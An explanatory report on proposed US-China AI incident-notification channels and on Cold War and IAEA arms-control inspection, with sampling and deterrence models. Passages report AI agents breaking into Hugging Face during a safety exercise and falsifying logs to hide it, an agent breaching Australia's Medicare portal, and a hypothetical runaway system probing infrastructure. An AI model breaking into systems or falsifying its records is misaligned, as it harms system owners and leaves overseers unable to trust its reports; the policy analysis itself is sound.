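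The Shenzhen meeting of 18–19 November produced no published framework. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports the Chinese account, in which Xi called for closer coordination against AI risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The White House had not released its own account by the next day, when Bessent discussed the trip in a television interview. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, he insisted that competition between the two countries would not affect this.

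Taken at face value, the new understanding goes well beyond the 2024 sentence, since it covers conventional war as well as nuclear weapons. But it is much less firmly established. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that it appears in no written statement released after the talks. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that they have yet to decide what counts as a major action or how much human involvement is enough. Giving an officer ten seconds to approve a machine's list of targets could therefore count as human involvement.

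UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan, reported on 21 November that the US and China had set the November exchange for the 27th. As of 5 December there is no public report that it took place or that the incident channel is working, though either could have happened without being announced. The next occasion for talks is the summit of the G20 group of large economies in Miami on 14–15 December. Xi plans to attend, according to Trump in AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). AI will have to compete for time there with tariff cuts and a trade truce that still need finishing.

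### Which incidents, and whose desk

The US and Chinese governments have announced a channel without saying what they should report through it. The day after the September agreement, Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody knew which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November, nobody outside the talks had learned more. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an incident meant a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line.

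The officials who negotiated the US-China channel for AI incidents deal with trade and finance, so they may not be the right people to answer it. An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks on a computer or the internet by itself, might break into a power company at night, and network engineers, and possibly generals, would need to know immediately. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said the job would probably need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the two countries' existing AI safety institutions. That would resemble the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, wants both leaders to be told quickly if an incident affects the systems that control nuclear weapons. The two proposals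 could be combined, with technical staff handling ordinary notices and following a rule for when to alert the leaders.

Finding a channel for these notices would be the least of the difficulties, because existing lines could carry them. Ruhl suggests that the American and Chinese governments might agree to discuss AI incidents over their 1998 hotline or the military telephone link added in 2008. In 2020, when American officials learned that China's military feared a surprise American attack, General Mark Milley reportedly used the military link to promise his Chinese counterpart that he would call ahead if one were coming.

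A bigger obstacle is that neither government owns most of the AI systems in question. A missile crew reports to its own high command, but a company's engineers may be the only people who know that their agent is not behaving as intended. Triolo argues that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, before they could agree on a threshold for telling each other. In 2024 Ruhl cited Biden's executive order on AI, which required American developers to report their largest training runs to the government, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

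Proposals for what should trigger a notice draw on different parts of the Cold War record. Ruhl starts from the 1971 agreement. In one of his examples, an American military drone malfunctions in the South China Sea, and the US military would want to tell China that the drone's actions are unintended. In another, China learns that a laboratory in a third country has lost control of an advanced AI system, which is accumulating money on stock markets and probing critical infrastructure. China would then have reason to call even though the system isn't Chinese, much as the 1971 agreement requires each side to report unidentified objects on its radar.

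The US National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body that reported to Congress in 2021, preferred the 1972 naval agreement as its model. Its proposed International Autonomous Incidents Agreement would cover armed machines that operate close to the other side's forces. The naval precedent fits these machines closely, since uncrewed ships and aircraft could follow rules on distance and signalling much as crews do. It offers little guidance on software that moves through foreign networks.

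Ruhl also proposes, on the model of the launch notices, that each government announce major training runs and new military systems that use AI. Such events have a date, so nobody would need to judge how serious they were. But satellites can't detect the start of a particular training run as they can a missile launch, so a government could leave out its most important runs without its rivals noticing. It would also have a motive to do so, because an honest notice would reveal how far ahead it was.

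The contents of a notice have had less attention than the events that should trigger one. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same Straits Times article, asks how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that an AI agent loose in the other's infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. A bare assurance would not be enough, so the sender might have to hand over records of what the agent did and help to shut it down, which would be the counterpart of the 1971 duty to disarm a stray weapon. Such records can reveal the abilities of an unreleased model, and Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

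The records can also be wrong. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. They tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. A government that passed on such logs in good faith would mislead its rival, and would appear to have lied when the falsification was discovered.

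### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was not told until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to the magazine Information Age.

If the agent had instead entered a Chinese government portal, and the September channel had been open, OpenAI would still have had to notice the breach and tell an American agency. Officials there would have had to decide that it met the threshold and send a notice, and the Chinese desk would have had to pass it to whoever ran the portal. The real warning took at least two months to reach Canberra. A better line between the two governments would hardly have helped, because Australia is a close American ally and already has many ways of hearing from Washington.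 The delay arose before any government had a warning to send, unless American officials knew much earlier and kept quiet.

Whether the breach would have required a notice depends on which of the proposed triggers the two governments chose. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, expects the governments to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

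| Proposed trigger | Would the Medicare breach qualify? |
|---|---|
| An AI incident that could threaten national security (US proposal, September 2026) | Probably not, given its minor effects |
| An agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country (Triolo) | Yes |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | No |
| An accident or unexpected behaviour during AI research, or a deliberate attack using AI (Sisson) | Yes, if the agent was part of research or testing |
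| A planned major training run or new military AI system (Ruhl's advance notices) | No |

Unauthorised entry is a better trigger for a notice than harm, because the company can recognise it without knowing the consequences. On the day an unfamiliar program turns up inside a government system, the system's owners can't tell who sent it or whether it will do nothing or wipe the records, and this is when a misreading is most likely. By the time investigators can certify that the effects were minor, a notice has lost most of its value. A harm threshold would, however, limit the number of notices. Ruhl mentions that a public database of AI incidents already has thousands of entries, and if a desk forwarded every one, recipients would soon stop reading its messages. To keep the numbers down without a harm threshold, the two sides could restrict the trigger to entry into government networks and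 essential services, and let the technical desks handle routine cases.

The closest precedent for an accident in a private company's system may be a civilian one. After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station on 26 April 1986, Moscow said nothing publicly until the 28th, by which time workers at a Swedish plant had detected the radiation. By the end of September, governments had adopted a convention on early notification. It requires member states to report an accident promptly if the release may cross a border and could matter for safety in another country. The duty covers accidents at private companies under a state's jurisdiction as well as at the state's own facilities, and the convention lists what the notice should include, from the time and place to the presumed cause. An AI agreement could copy nearly all of these terms, but unreported accidents would be harder to detect.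 Neighbouring countries can detect fallout within days, whereas an intruder in a network may go unseen for months, so a company that stays silent has a fair chance of not being caught. The duty to report would therefore need domestic penalties, and neither government has said that it plans any for this purpose.

### Is a notice worth having if it restrains nothing?

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, accepts the most common complaint about the September agreement, which is that the dialogue and the channel would not slow AI development in either country or change the balance between them, and come with no enforcement or verification. She concludes that they are not arms control, although they could count as arms control under Schelling and Halperin's broader definition. She would judge them as confidence-building measures, which she takes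 to be voluntary and non-binding. The Cold War agreements were firmer because they bound both governments to send notices.

Supporters of a US-China alert system for AI see its modest scope as an advantage. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing says that such a system requires the two countries to recognise that they share some vulnerabilities, but not to trust each other first. He would start with named contacts, classes of incident and emergency procedures. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks that September's limited results may be close to the most that the two countries' relationship allows.

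Sceptics doubt that anyone will use the system. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, agrees that it could easily be set up and could build confidence, but he questions whether the two sides will use it effectively and expects companies to keep seeking an advantage as they did before. Lim and Kok recall that Chinese officials did not take American calls after US aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

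That record is a weaker objection to notices than to hotlines, because a written notice, unlike a phone call, can be useful even if nobody answers, provided someone reads it. China's warning before its 2024 missile test suggests that it will send notices when it sees a benefit. A notice is more likely to fail because nobody sends it. A company may keep quiet about an accident, or officials may prefer not to reveal an embarrassing one to a competitor.

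A government that had deliberately broken into a rival's networks could also use the channel to blame a runaway agent, a worse possibility that the proposals mostly overlook. The excuse is now believable because agents have done such things. Missile notices have never had this problem to the same degree, because few governments would fire a missile at a rival and hope to pass it off as a mistake. Requiring the sender to stop the agent and hand over its records would make the excuse harder to use, and a government that reported the same accident every few months would lose credibility, but the first false notice might well succeed.

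Some of the uncertainty could be resolved with little effort. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, proposed in May that the two countries run joint or parallel exercises on AI-related risks. An exercise based on a breach like the Australian one would show how long a warning takes to get from a company's engineers to the right office in the other capital, and whether anyone is there to receive it.

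## How inspections detect cheating

Inspectors have to visit sites in person because satellites can confirm a notice of a missile launch but can't show how many missiles are inside a shed or how much plutonium is in a storage tank.

Most inspection systems add measures in the same order, starting with a declaration in which a state lists what it holds and where. Inspectors then visit the declared sites and count everything to set a baseline. Routine visits check that changes since then match the records. Short-notice visits do the same but leave the owner little time to hide violations. At a few sites, such as a factory that ships missiles every month, inspectors are stationed continuously.

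A declaration can be incorrect, as when a drum listed as full of uranium holds sand, or incomplete, as when a whole factory is missing from the list. Inspectors can check each item on the list, but they have no list of what was left out, and several of the worst failures of inspection involved things that nobody had declared. States also watch each other with their own satellites and other remote sensors, known as national technical means. These can search a whole country without its permission, which helps reveal undeclared sites. But they can't see inside buildings, and the government that owns them may not want to share its evidence.

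### The INF Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union used all of these steps in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. A total ban is easier to check than a ceiling because, once the owners have destroyed their declared missiles, any missile an inspector finds is a violation, and the inspector doesn't need to know how many others there are.

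The two governments exchanged lists of missiles, launchers and sites. In July and August 1988 American teams counted what was at roughly 130 sites on the Soviet side, and Soviet teams did the same at about 30 on the American side. Over the next three years inspectors watched crews burn, crush and blow up the missiles. By 1 June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846, a total of 2,692. The treaty let each country remove the nuclear explosives and guidance systems before destroying a missile, so it did not eliminate the material for the bombs.

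Each side could also make up to 185 short-notice visits to sites on the lists: 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. A team gave at least 16 hours' notice of its arrival but named the site only after it had landed. The hosts then had nine hours to get the team there, which was enough time to lock away some papers but hardly enough to empty a missile base under satellite surveillance.

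Up to 30 American inspectors lived at the gate of a missile plant in Votkinsk, east of Moscow, and up to 30 Soviet inspectors lived at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty permitted. The two missiles had similar first stages, so the plant could have shipped a banned missile in an SS-25 canister. The Americans therefore measured every vehicle large enough to hide an SS-20 and installed an X-ray machine to look inside the canisters. In March 1990 the plant shipped several missiles without letting the inspectors X-ray them, and the two governments had to negotiate how the machine would work.

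Inspectors faced the same problem at bases in the field. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors told SS-20 missiles from SS-25s by measuring neutrons, which nuclear warheads give off. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one, so the pattern of neutrons around the canister was different. Six times a year, Washington could also ask Moscow to open the roofs of the shelters at an SS-25 base within six hours and display the missiles in the open, where satellites could see them.

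All this gave good evidence that the declarations were correct, but much weaker evidence that they were complete. East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had dozens of SS-23s, another banned type, which Moscow had supplied before the treaty and never mentioned. Inspectors did not find these missiles, which came to light in 1990 after East Germany disclosed its own.

The right to inspect ended on 31 May 2001, but the ban had no end date. According to the US government, Russia later began testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. Dan Coats, then the director of national intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had tried to disguise the violation by flying the missile well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some tests, and then flying the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile one. An observer would have had to connect the two sets of tests to see a violation.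 The United States accused Russia publicly in 2014 and left the treaty on 2 August 2019. Russia denied the charge and made accusations of its own.

The inspections might not have caught the missile even if they had not expired. Its manufacturer was in Yekaterinburg, so the inspectors at Votkinsk would never have seen it leave the factory, and nobody can tell a missile's range from its canister. The evidence came from remote sensors and other intelligence. The United States kept much of it secret, which made it harder to convince others.

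### How many items to check

Inspectors at a missile base can count everything. At a plant that makes reactor fuel, they check a random sample because there may be thousands of containers, and each takes time to measure properly.

Suppose a list has N items, of which d are false or missing, and inspectors check n. The chance that one particular false item escapes is 1 − n/N. If each one escapes independently, the chance that all of them do is (1 − n/N)^d. Inspectors decide what chance of missing everything they can accept, call it β, and set the two equal. Solving for n gives

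n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

If inspectors want a 90% chance of finding at least one false item among 100, β is 0.1. If ten items are false, n is 100 × (1 − 0.1^(1/10)), or about 20.6, so inspectors need 21 checks. If only one is false, they need 90.

| False items among 100 | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5 |
| 10 | 21 |
| 5 | 37 |
| 2 | 69 |
| 1 | 90 |

The formula can slightly overstate the number of checks needed, because inspectors don't check the same item twice. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the exact calculation requires the same number of checks or up to three fewer. When ten of 100 items are false, the exact calculation requires 20 checks. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection*, trace the approximation to the early 1990s, when inspectors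 worked out their samples on hand-held calculators.

The number of checks inspectors need depends much less on the size of the list than on the share of it that is false. If 1,000 items out of 10,000 are false, they need only 23 checks, about the same as for ten in 100. To find one false item in 10,000, they need 9,000. Sampling therefore finds large violations with few checks but needs many to find small ones. That is tolerable when small violations do little harm, as with a few extra rifles, but much less so when the missing item is a nuclear weapon.

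The formula also assumes that an inspector who picks a false item will recognise it. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), which examines how to search satellites for hidden warheads, allows for mistakes. If inspectors check a fraction f of the items, and each check recognises a false item with probability κ, the chance of missing all d false items is roughly (1 − κf)^d. With ten false items and a fifth of the list checked, inspectors miss all ten about 11% of the time with a perfect instrument and 35% of the time with one that works half the time.

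A cheat can exploit this by choosing how many containers to take material from. Emptying a few containers leaves few false items to find, but each is easy to recognise. If the cheat instead takes a little from many containers, there are more false items to find, but the inspector needs a much better instrument to notice that any one is missing material. Lee and colleagues describe how inspectors respond by using quick, crude tests on some items and slow, precise ones on others. They also criticise the method for assuming that the cheat takes the same amount from every container.

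Repeated visits help if the false items are not moved between visits. If an inspection has only a one-in-five chance of detecting cheating and is repeated every year with a fresh random sample, the chance of detecting it at least once in ten years is 89%, though ten years may be far too late.

### Safeguards on nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses this kind of sampling to check that governments are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. These checks, called safeguards, are based on the "significant quantity", which the IAEA's glossary defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can't be excluded. It is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is 25 kg of that isotope.

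The significant quantity determines d in the formula. If each of 100 containers holds 0.8 kg of plutonium, a state must take ten to get 8 kg, and inspectors need 21 checks. If each holds 4 kg, the state must take only two, and inspectors need 69. Significant quantities allow for losses in manufacturing, but they are not obviously cautious, since the bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

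Inspectors also have to find a diversion soon enough for it to matter. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn each type of nuclear material into metal parts for a weapon. The estimate is 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds of either, one to three months for spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* sets out the agency's principle that inspectors should detect a diversion within roughly the time estimated for the material involved.

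For spent fuel, the detection goal matches the conversion time fairly well. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013) gives the goal for the plutonium in spent fuel as at least a 90% chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within 90 days. The match is worse for highly enriched uranium, where the goal is one month, as the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran in a letter that July. A state that already had the uranium as metal, and had prepared everything else, might finish the bomb parts before the next check. But the conversion times assume that the state has already built its workshops and tested its methods, which few could do unnoticed, and they leave out the time needed to assemble the bomb.

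In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also ran nearly 1,400 cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and bought over 2,800 commercial satellite images. Cameras and seals spare inspectors a great deal of counting. If a store was full when an inspector sealed it, and the seal is intact a year later, the inspector has little reason to measure the contents again.

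The glossary lists ways to evade these checks, such as replacing missing fuel with dummies or borrowing material from another plant until the inspectors have gone. Short-notice visits make both harder. At some plants, the operator sends its daily records to a secure electronic mailbox before it knows whether inspectors are coming, so when they arrive at random it can't change the records to match the material on site.

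### What Iraq did not declare

Iraq passed IAEA inspections for years while it was trying to build a nuclear bomb. It had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Inspectors came about twice a year to Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, to check its declared reactor fuel. They found everything in order, including in November 1990.

By then, thousands of Iraqis were working on the weapons programme. Some worked at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors did not enter because Iraq had declared no nuclear material there. At Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, engineers had installed calutrons, machines that use large magnets to separate uranium-235 from the rest of the uranium. Few people were looking for calutrons, because the United States had used them for its first bomb and then abandoned them as inefficient.

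American satellites and spies also missed most of Iraq's nuclear sites. When the air war began in January 1991, planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. Inspectors later found more than twenty, because the UN Security Council had given them far wider powers after Iraq's defeat than the IAEA normally has. That June, they photographed trucks carrying calutron parts away from a military base near Fallujah while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots over their heads.

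Iraq also planned to cheat with the material it had declared. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel under safeguards and make one weapon. Inspections were six months apart, so Iraq could hope to make substantial progress before inspectors counted the fuel again, but the bombing stopped the effort.

The IAEA responded in 1993 with Programme 93+2, which aimed to help its inspectors check whether declarations were complete. It led in May 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement. States that sign it must declare much more, including nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, the purpose of each building on a nuclear site, and the manufacture and export of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit places with no declared material, usually at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice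 for a building on a site where they are already working. They can also wipe surfaces with a cloth and have a laboratory test it for invisible particles of enriched uranium, which can show what a building once held.

Under these rules, Iraq would have struggled to hide what it was doing at Tuwaitha. It is less certain that inspectors would have discovered Tarmiya, because they would have needed a reason to go there, perhaps a satellite image or a tip from a company that had sold Iraq equipment. The IAEA now collects both kinds of information, but the protocol does not let inspectors search a country at will.

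The agency's conclusions for 2025 show how much harder it is to check that a declaration is complete than to check the material it lists. The Egyptian news site El Balad reports that 138 states with full safeguards agreements also had the Additional Protocol in force. For 75 of them, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For the other 63, it concluded this only for the declared material, because it was still assessing whether there was any undeclared material. It reached the same limited conclusion for 32 states without the protocol. It drew no conclusion for 11 states, which have little or no nuclear material and still use an old form of agreement. The IAEA (2025) explains that this form restricts inspection too much to support a conclusion.

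Inspectors need access to reach even a limited conclusion. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) records that the International Atomic Energy Agency could not draw a conclusion for 2025 about the Iranian nuclear material it had been unable to verify.

AI agreements would need the same two kinds of check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking how a developer uses its declared computing power from checking that nobody has a hidden data centre.

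### The right to look anywhere

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member that suspects something undeclared request a challenge inspection at any place in another member state. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) also visit declared plants routinely, and by July 2023 they had verified the destruction of all the declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes.

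The accused government has no right to refuse the inspection, and may get as little as 12 hours' warning before the inspectors land. The OPCW's executive council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to stop it within 12 hours. But the accused government can negotiate over how much the inspectors will see, and has up to 108 hours (four and a half days) after they arrive in the country to let them into the site. That is long enough to remove documents and some equipment, though traces of a chemical may survive a cleaning.

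No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. A state that did so might have to reveal how it learned of the site. If the inspectors then found nothing, because the tip was wrong or the evidence was gone, the suspect would look innocent. The accuser could also expect a demand to search its own laboratories in return. Defenders of the system reply that the threat of an inspection may deter cheating even if no state ever requests one. This is possible, but after nearly thirty years without a request, a government planning to cheat could reasonably expect not to face one.

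The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections. A member that suspects another can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet Union began to expand its biological weapons programme, much of it under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the laboratory but could not prove it, and the outside world learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

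It is unclear how much inspections would have helped. The tanks that grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. A laboratory can kill and wash away a culture in hours, then grow a new one from a single vial. Biology has no threshold equivalent to 8 kg of plutonium, so inspectors who counted containers would not know how many were cause for concern.

Iraq offers some evidence to the contrary. After 1991, UN inspectors compared its imports of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria, with the amount its hospitals could have used. About 17 tonnes were unaccounted for, and in July 1995, after months of questioning, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons agents. But the inspectors had several years to work and powers imposed on Iraq after its defeat, which no state is likely to grant voluntarily.

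Governments negotiated for years over inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that it would fail to catch cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and biodefence research. In December 2022 the convention's members set up a working group to strengthen it, with verification on the agenda. The group was supposed to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, but it decides by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. President Trump told the UN in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban with an AI verification system, without explaining how it would work. The convention still has no inspections, and its next review conference is due by the end of 2027.

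### Confirming a fact without learning the secret

Owners of dangerous technology usually have secrets that are legal to keep. A chemical company may want to protect a recipe, and a government with nuclear weapons must not teach foreign inspectors how to design them.

Managed access is the simplest solution, and both the Additional Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention allow it. The hosts can cover a machine, switch off computer screens, or let inspectors pick a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. Because a cover that protects a trade secret could also hide a violation, the hosts are expected to settle the inspectors' doubts in some other way, for instance by letting them measure the covered object. Under New START, Russian and American inspectors counted warheads beneath covers.

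Measurements can leak secrets too, because a warhead's gamma rays reveal what it is made of, and a good detector placed close to it may reveal something of its design. An information barrier puts the detector and its computer inside a sealed box that shows only a green or a red light. British and Norwegian scientists built such a box and, from 2007, ran exercises in dismantling a mock weapon, with radioactive cobalt standing in for the plutonium. Norway played the nuclear-armed host and Britain sent the inspectors. The scientists found that inspectors could follow an object through dismantlement without seeing inside it, but had more trouble establishing that the object was a real weapon to begin with.

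Both sides must also trust the box. The host worries that it secretly stores what it measures, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show green falsely. If they build several identical boxes, the inspector can pick one at random to use and another to take apart, although the host may not let anyone take apart a box that has been near a warhead.

In 2016, Sébastien Philippe and colleagues, a Princeton-led team, tested a method that never records the secret. They fired neutrons through an object at a set of detectors filled with tiny droplets, which turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them. An ordinary measurement would produce an image of the object, with fewer bubbles where it blocked more neutrons. To prevent this, the host secretly loads each detector with bubbles beforehand. Suppose the two sides agree that every detector should finish with 1,000 bubbles, and the host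 knows that a genuine object will add 300 to a particular detector, so the host loads that one with 700. A genuine object brings every detector to about 1,000, and the inspector sees a blank image, while a fake leaves some detectors too high or too low.

The team used arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes in place of warheads. The picture was blank except for random variation when the object matched the reference arrangement, and it showed the differences when the team changed the arrangement.

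The host could still cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake. To guard against this, the inspector chooses at random which set of detectors goes behind the object being inspected and which goes behind a reference object known to be genuine. A host who had doctored one set would escape detection half the time, but would have only a 3% chance of escaping it five times in a row.

Metal cubes are much simpler than warheads, and no treaty has yet used the method. It also requires a genuine warhead as a reference, which inspectors can't open either. The usual suggestion is to let inspectors take the reference warhead from a randomly chosen deployed missile, on the theory that no country would arm those missiles with fakes.

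## What happens after a violation is found

An inspector who catches a government cheating can only report it, and other governments must then decide how to respond. The American strategist Fred Iklé thought experts had given this decision far too little attention. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection will not deter a government that expects to gain more from cheating than it will suffer once caught.

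### When cheating pays

Suppose a government that complies gains and loses nothing. If it cheats, it wins G when nobody catches it in time and suffers a penalty P when somebody does. Call the chance of being caught in time q. Cheating does not pay if

q × P > (1 − q) × G

which is the same as q > G / (G + P). If G is 10 and P is 5, q must exceed 10/15, or two thirds. At q = 0.6 the cheat can expect to win 4 and lose 3, so cheating is worthwhile. At q = 0.7 it can expect to win 3 and lose 3.5. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition from a game between an inspector and a state.

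| Situation | G | P | q must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case above | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| A heavy penalty that the cheat believes in | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| The cheat expects the penalty of 5 only one time in five | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| The cheat expects no penalty | 10 | 0 | No chance is high enough |
| The gain is decisive | 1,000 | 5 | 99.5% |

A government that expects cheating to give it lasting dominance is very hard to deter by inspection alone. The 90% chance of detection that nuclear inspectors aim for would fall well short of deterring it. Better inspection also doesn't deter a government that expects to go unpunished even if it is caught.

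Iklé explained why a cheat might not expect to be punished. The injured country might only rebuild the forces it had given up, which he called a restorative measure. The cheat would then be no worse off than before the agreement, and would have had a chance of getting away with it. Iklé summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He thought that to deter cheating, other countries must be ready to go further, by spending more on defence and risking a faster arms race. Those steps also hurt the country that takes them, so a cheat may doubt that any country will.

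But losing the agreement can itself be a penalty, if the cheat valued it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between two rival countries. In its example, keeping the pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret breakout is worth 3.2, and a return to open racing is worth 1.0. A country therefore gains 0.7 if it cheats successfully and loses 1.5 if it is caught, so a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter it. These values are illustrative, and deterring a government that cared more about winning would require a higher chance of detection. At 32%, a government that broke out anyway would still have a 68% chance of success.

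### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a party would need, after abandoning a limit, to obtain what the limit was meant to prevent. It determines what "in time" means in the formula. If a state can finish a bomb in three months, inspectors who discover the missing uranium in the fourth month are too late to prevent the bomb. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) includes this in its mathematics as a "critical time", the longest a violation can go undetected before the agreement fails in its purpose.

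The response also takes time. Suppose inspectors visit every 30 days, a laboratory needs 14 days to test their samples, and governments need 60 days to agree on what to do. In the worst case, the response comes 104 days after the violation. That is two weeks too late if breakout takes 90 days, but leaves more than eight months to spare if it takes a year. Negotiators can therefore improve an agreement without adding inspectors by choosing limits that slow breakout.

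In Gan's model, the chance of detecting a breakout in time falls as the window shrinks, even if monitoring stays the same. Monitoring with a 32% chance of catching a breakout within 12 months has only about a 17% chance of catching it within six. The window for AI could shrink during a pause, because the two countries would keep acquiring chips.

### The Iran nuclear deal

Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action on 14 July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It accepted limits designed to lengthen its breakout time in return for sanctions relief. American officials measured breakout time as the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, excluding the further months needed to build the weapon. They estimated that the deal lengthened breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

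| | Before the deal | Limit under the deal | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium | About 19,000 | 6,104, with 5,060 enriching | 10 years |
| Stock of low-enriched uranium | About 10 tonnes | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Highest enrichment | About 20%, until a 2014 interim deal | 3.67% | 15 years |

The limits on centrifuges and on the stock of enriched uranium reinforced each other. Enriching natural uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 units of separating work, and each of the 5,060 permitted centrifuges did slightly less than one unit a year, so together they would have needed more than a year. A large stock of uranium already enriched to 3.67% would have shortened this considerably, because reaching that level takes well over half the work of reaching the 90% used in weapons. Iran also removed the core of its unfinished reactor at Arak, which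 could have made plutonium, and filled the core with concrete.

IAEA inspectors could visit the main enrichment plant at Natanz every day, and instruments there measured enrichment continuously. The agency also monitored uranium mills and the workshops that made centrifuge parts, so Iran would have had to hide a whole supply chain to equip a secret plant. If Iran refused access to an undeclared site, a fixed procedure was supposed to settle the dispute within 24 days.

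The parties had also agreed on a penalty in advance. Under a procedure known as snapback, any party could complain of a serious breach, and the old UN sanctions on Iran would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia or China could normally veto new sanctions, but under snapback a veto could only stop the Council from keeping the old ones lifted.

President Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the main limits. Critics of the deal had serious objections, including that its limits would expire. Barack Obama, whose government negotiated it, had conceded that breakout time could shrink almost to zero by about the thirteenth year. But these objections were to the deal's terms, and Iran was now suffering the penalty for a violation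 it had not committed. If sanctions come whether or not a state cheats, they give it no reason to comply, so P is zero. Avenhaus finds a milder version of this problem with false alarms, which make complying less attractive because they hurt honest states too.

Iran waited a year before it began to exceed the limits, and by April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%. In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official, Colin Kahl, said that Iran's breakout time had fallen from about 12 months to about 12 days. Inspectors reported on the growing stock every three months, but they knew less about the centrifuges, because Iran had ended the deal's extra monitoring and, in June 2022, removed the IAEA's cameras. According to the IAEA (2025), inspectors will never be able to reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran made after that.

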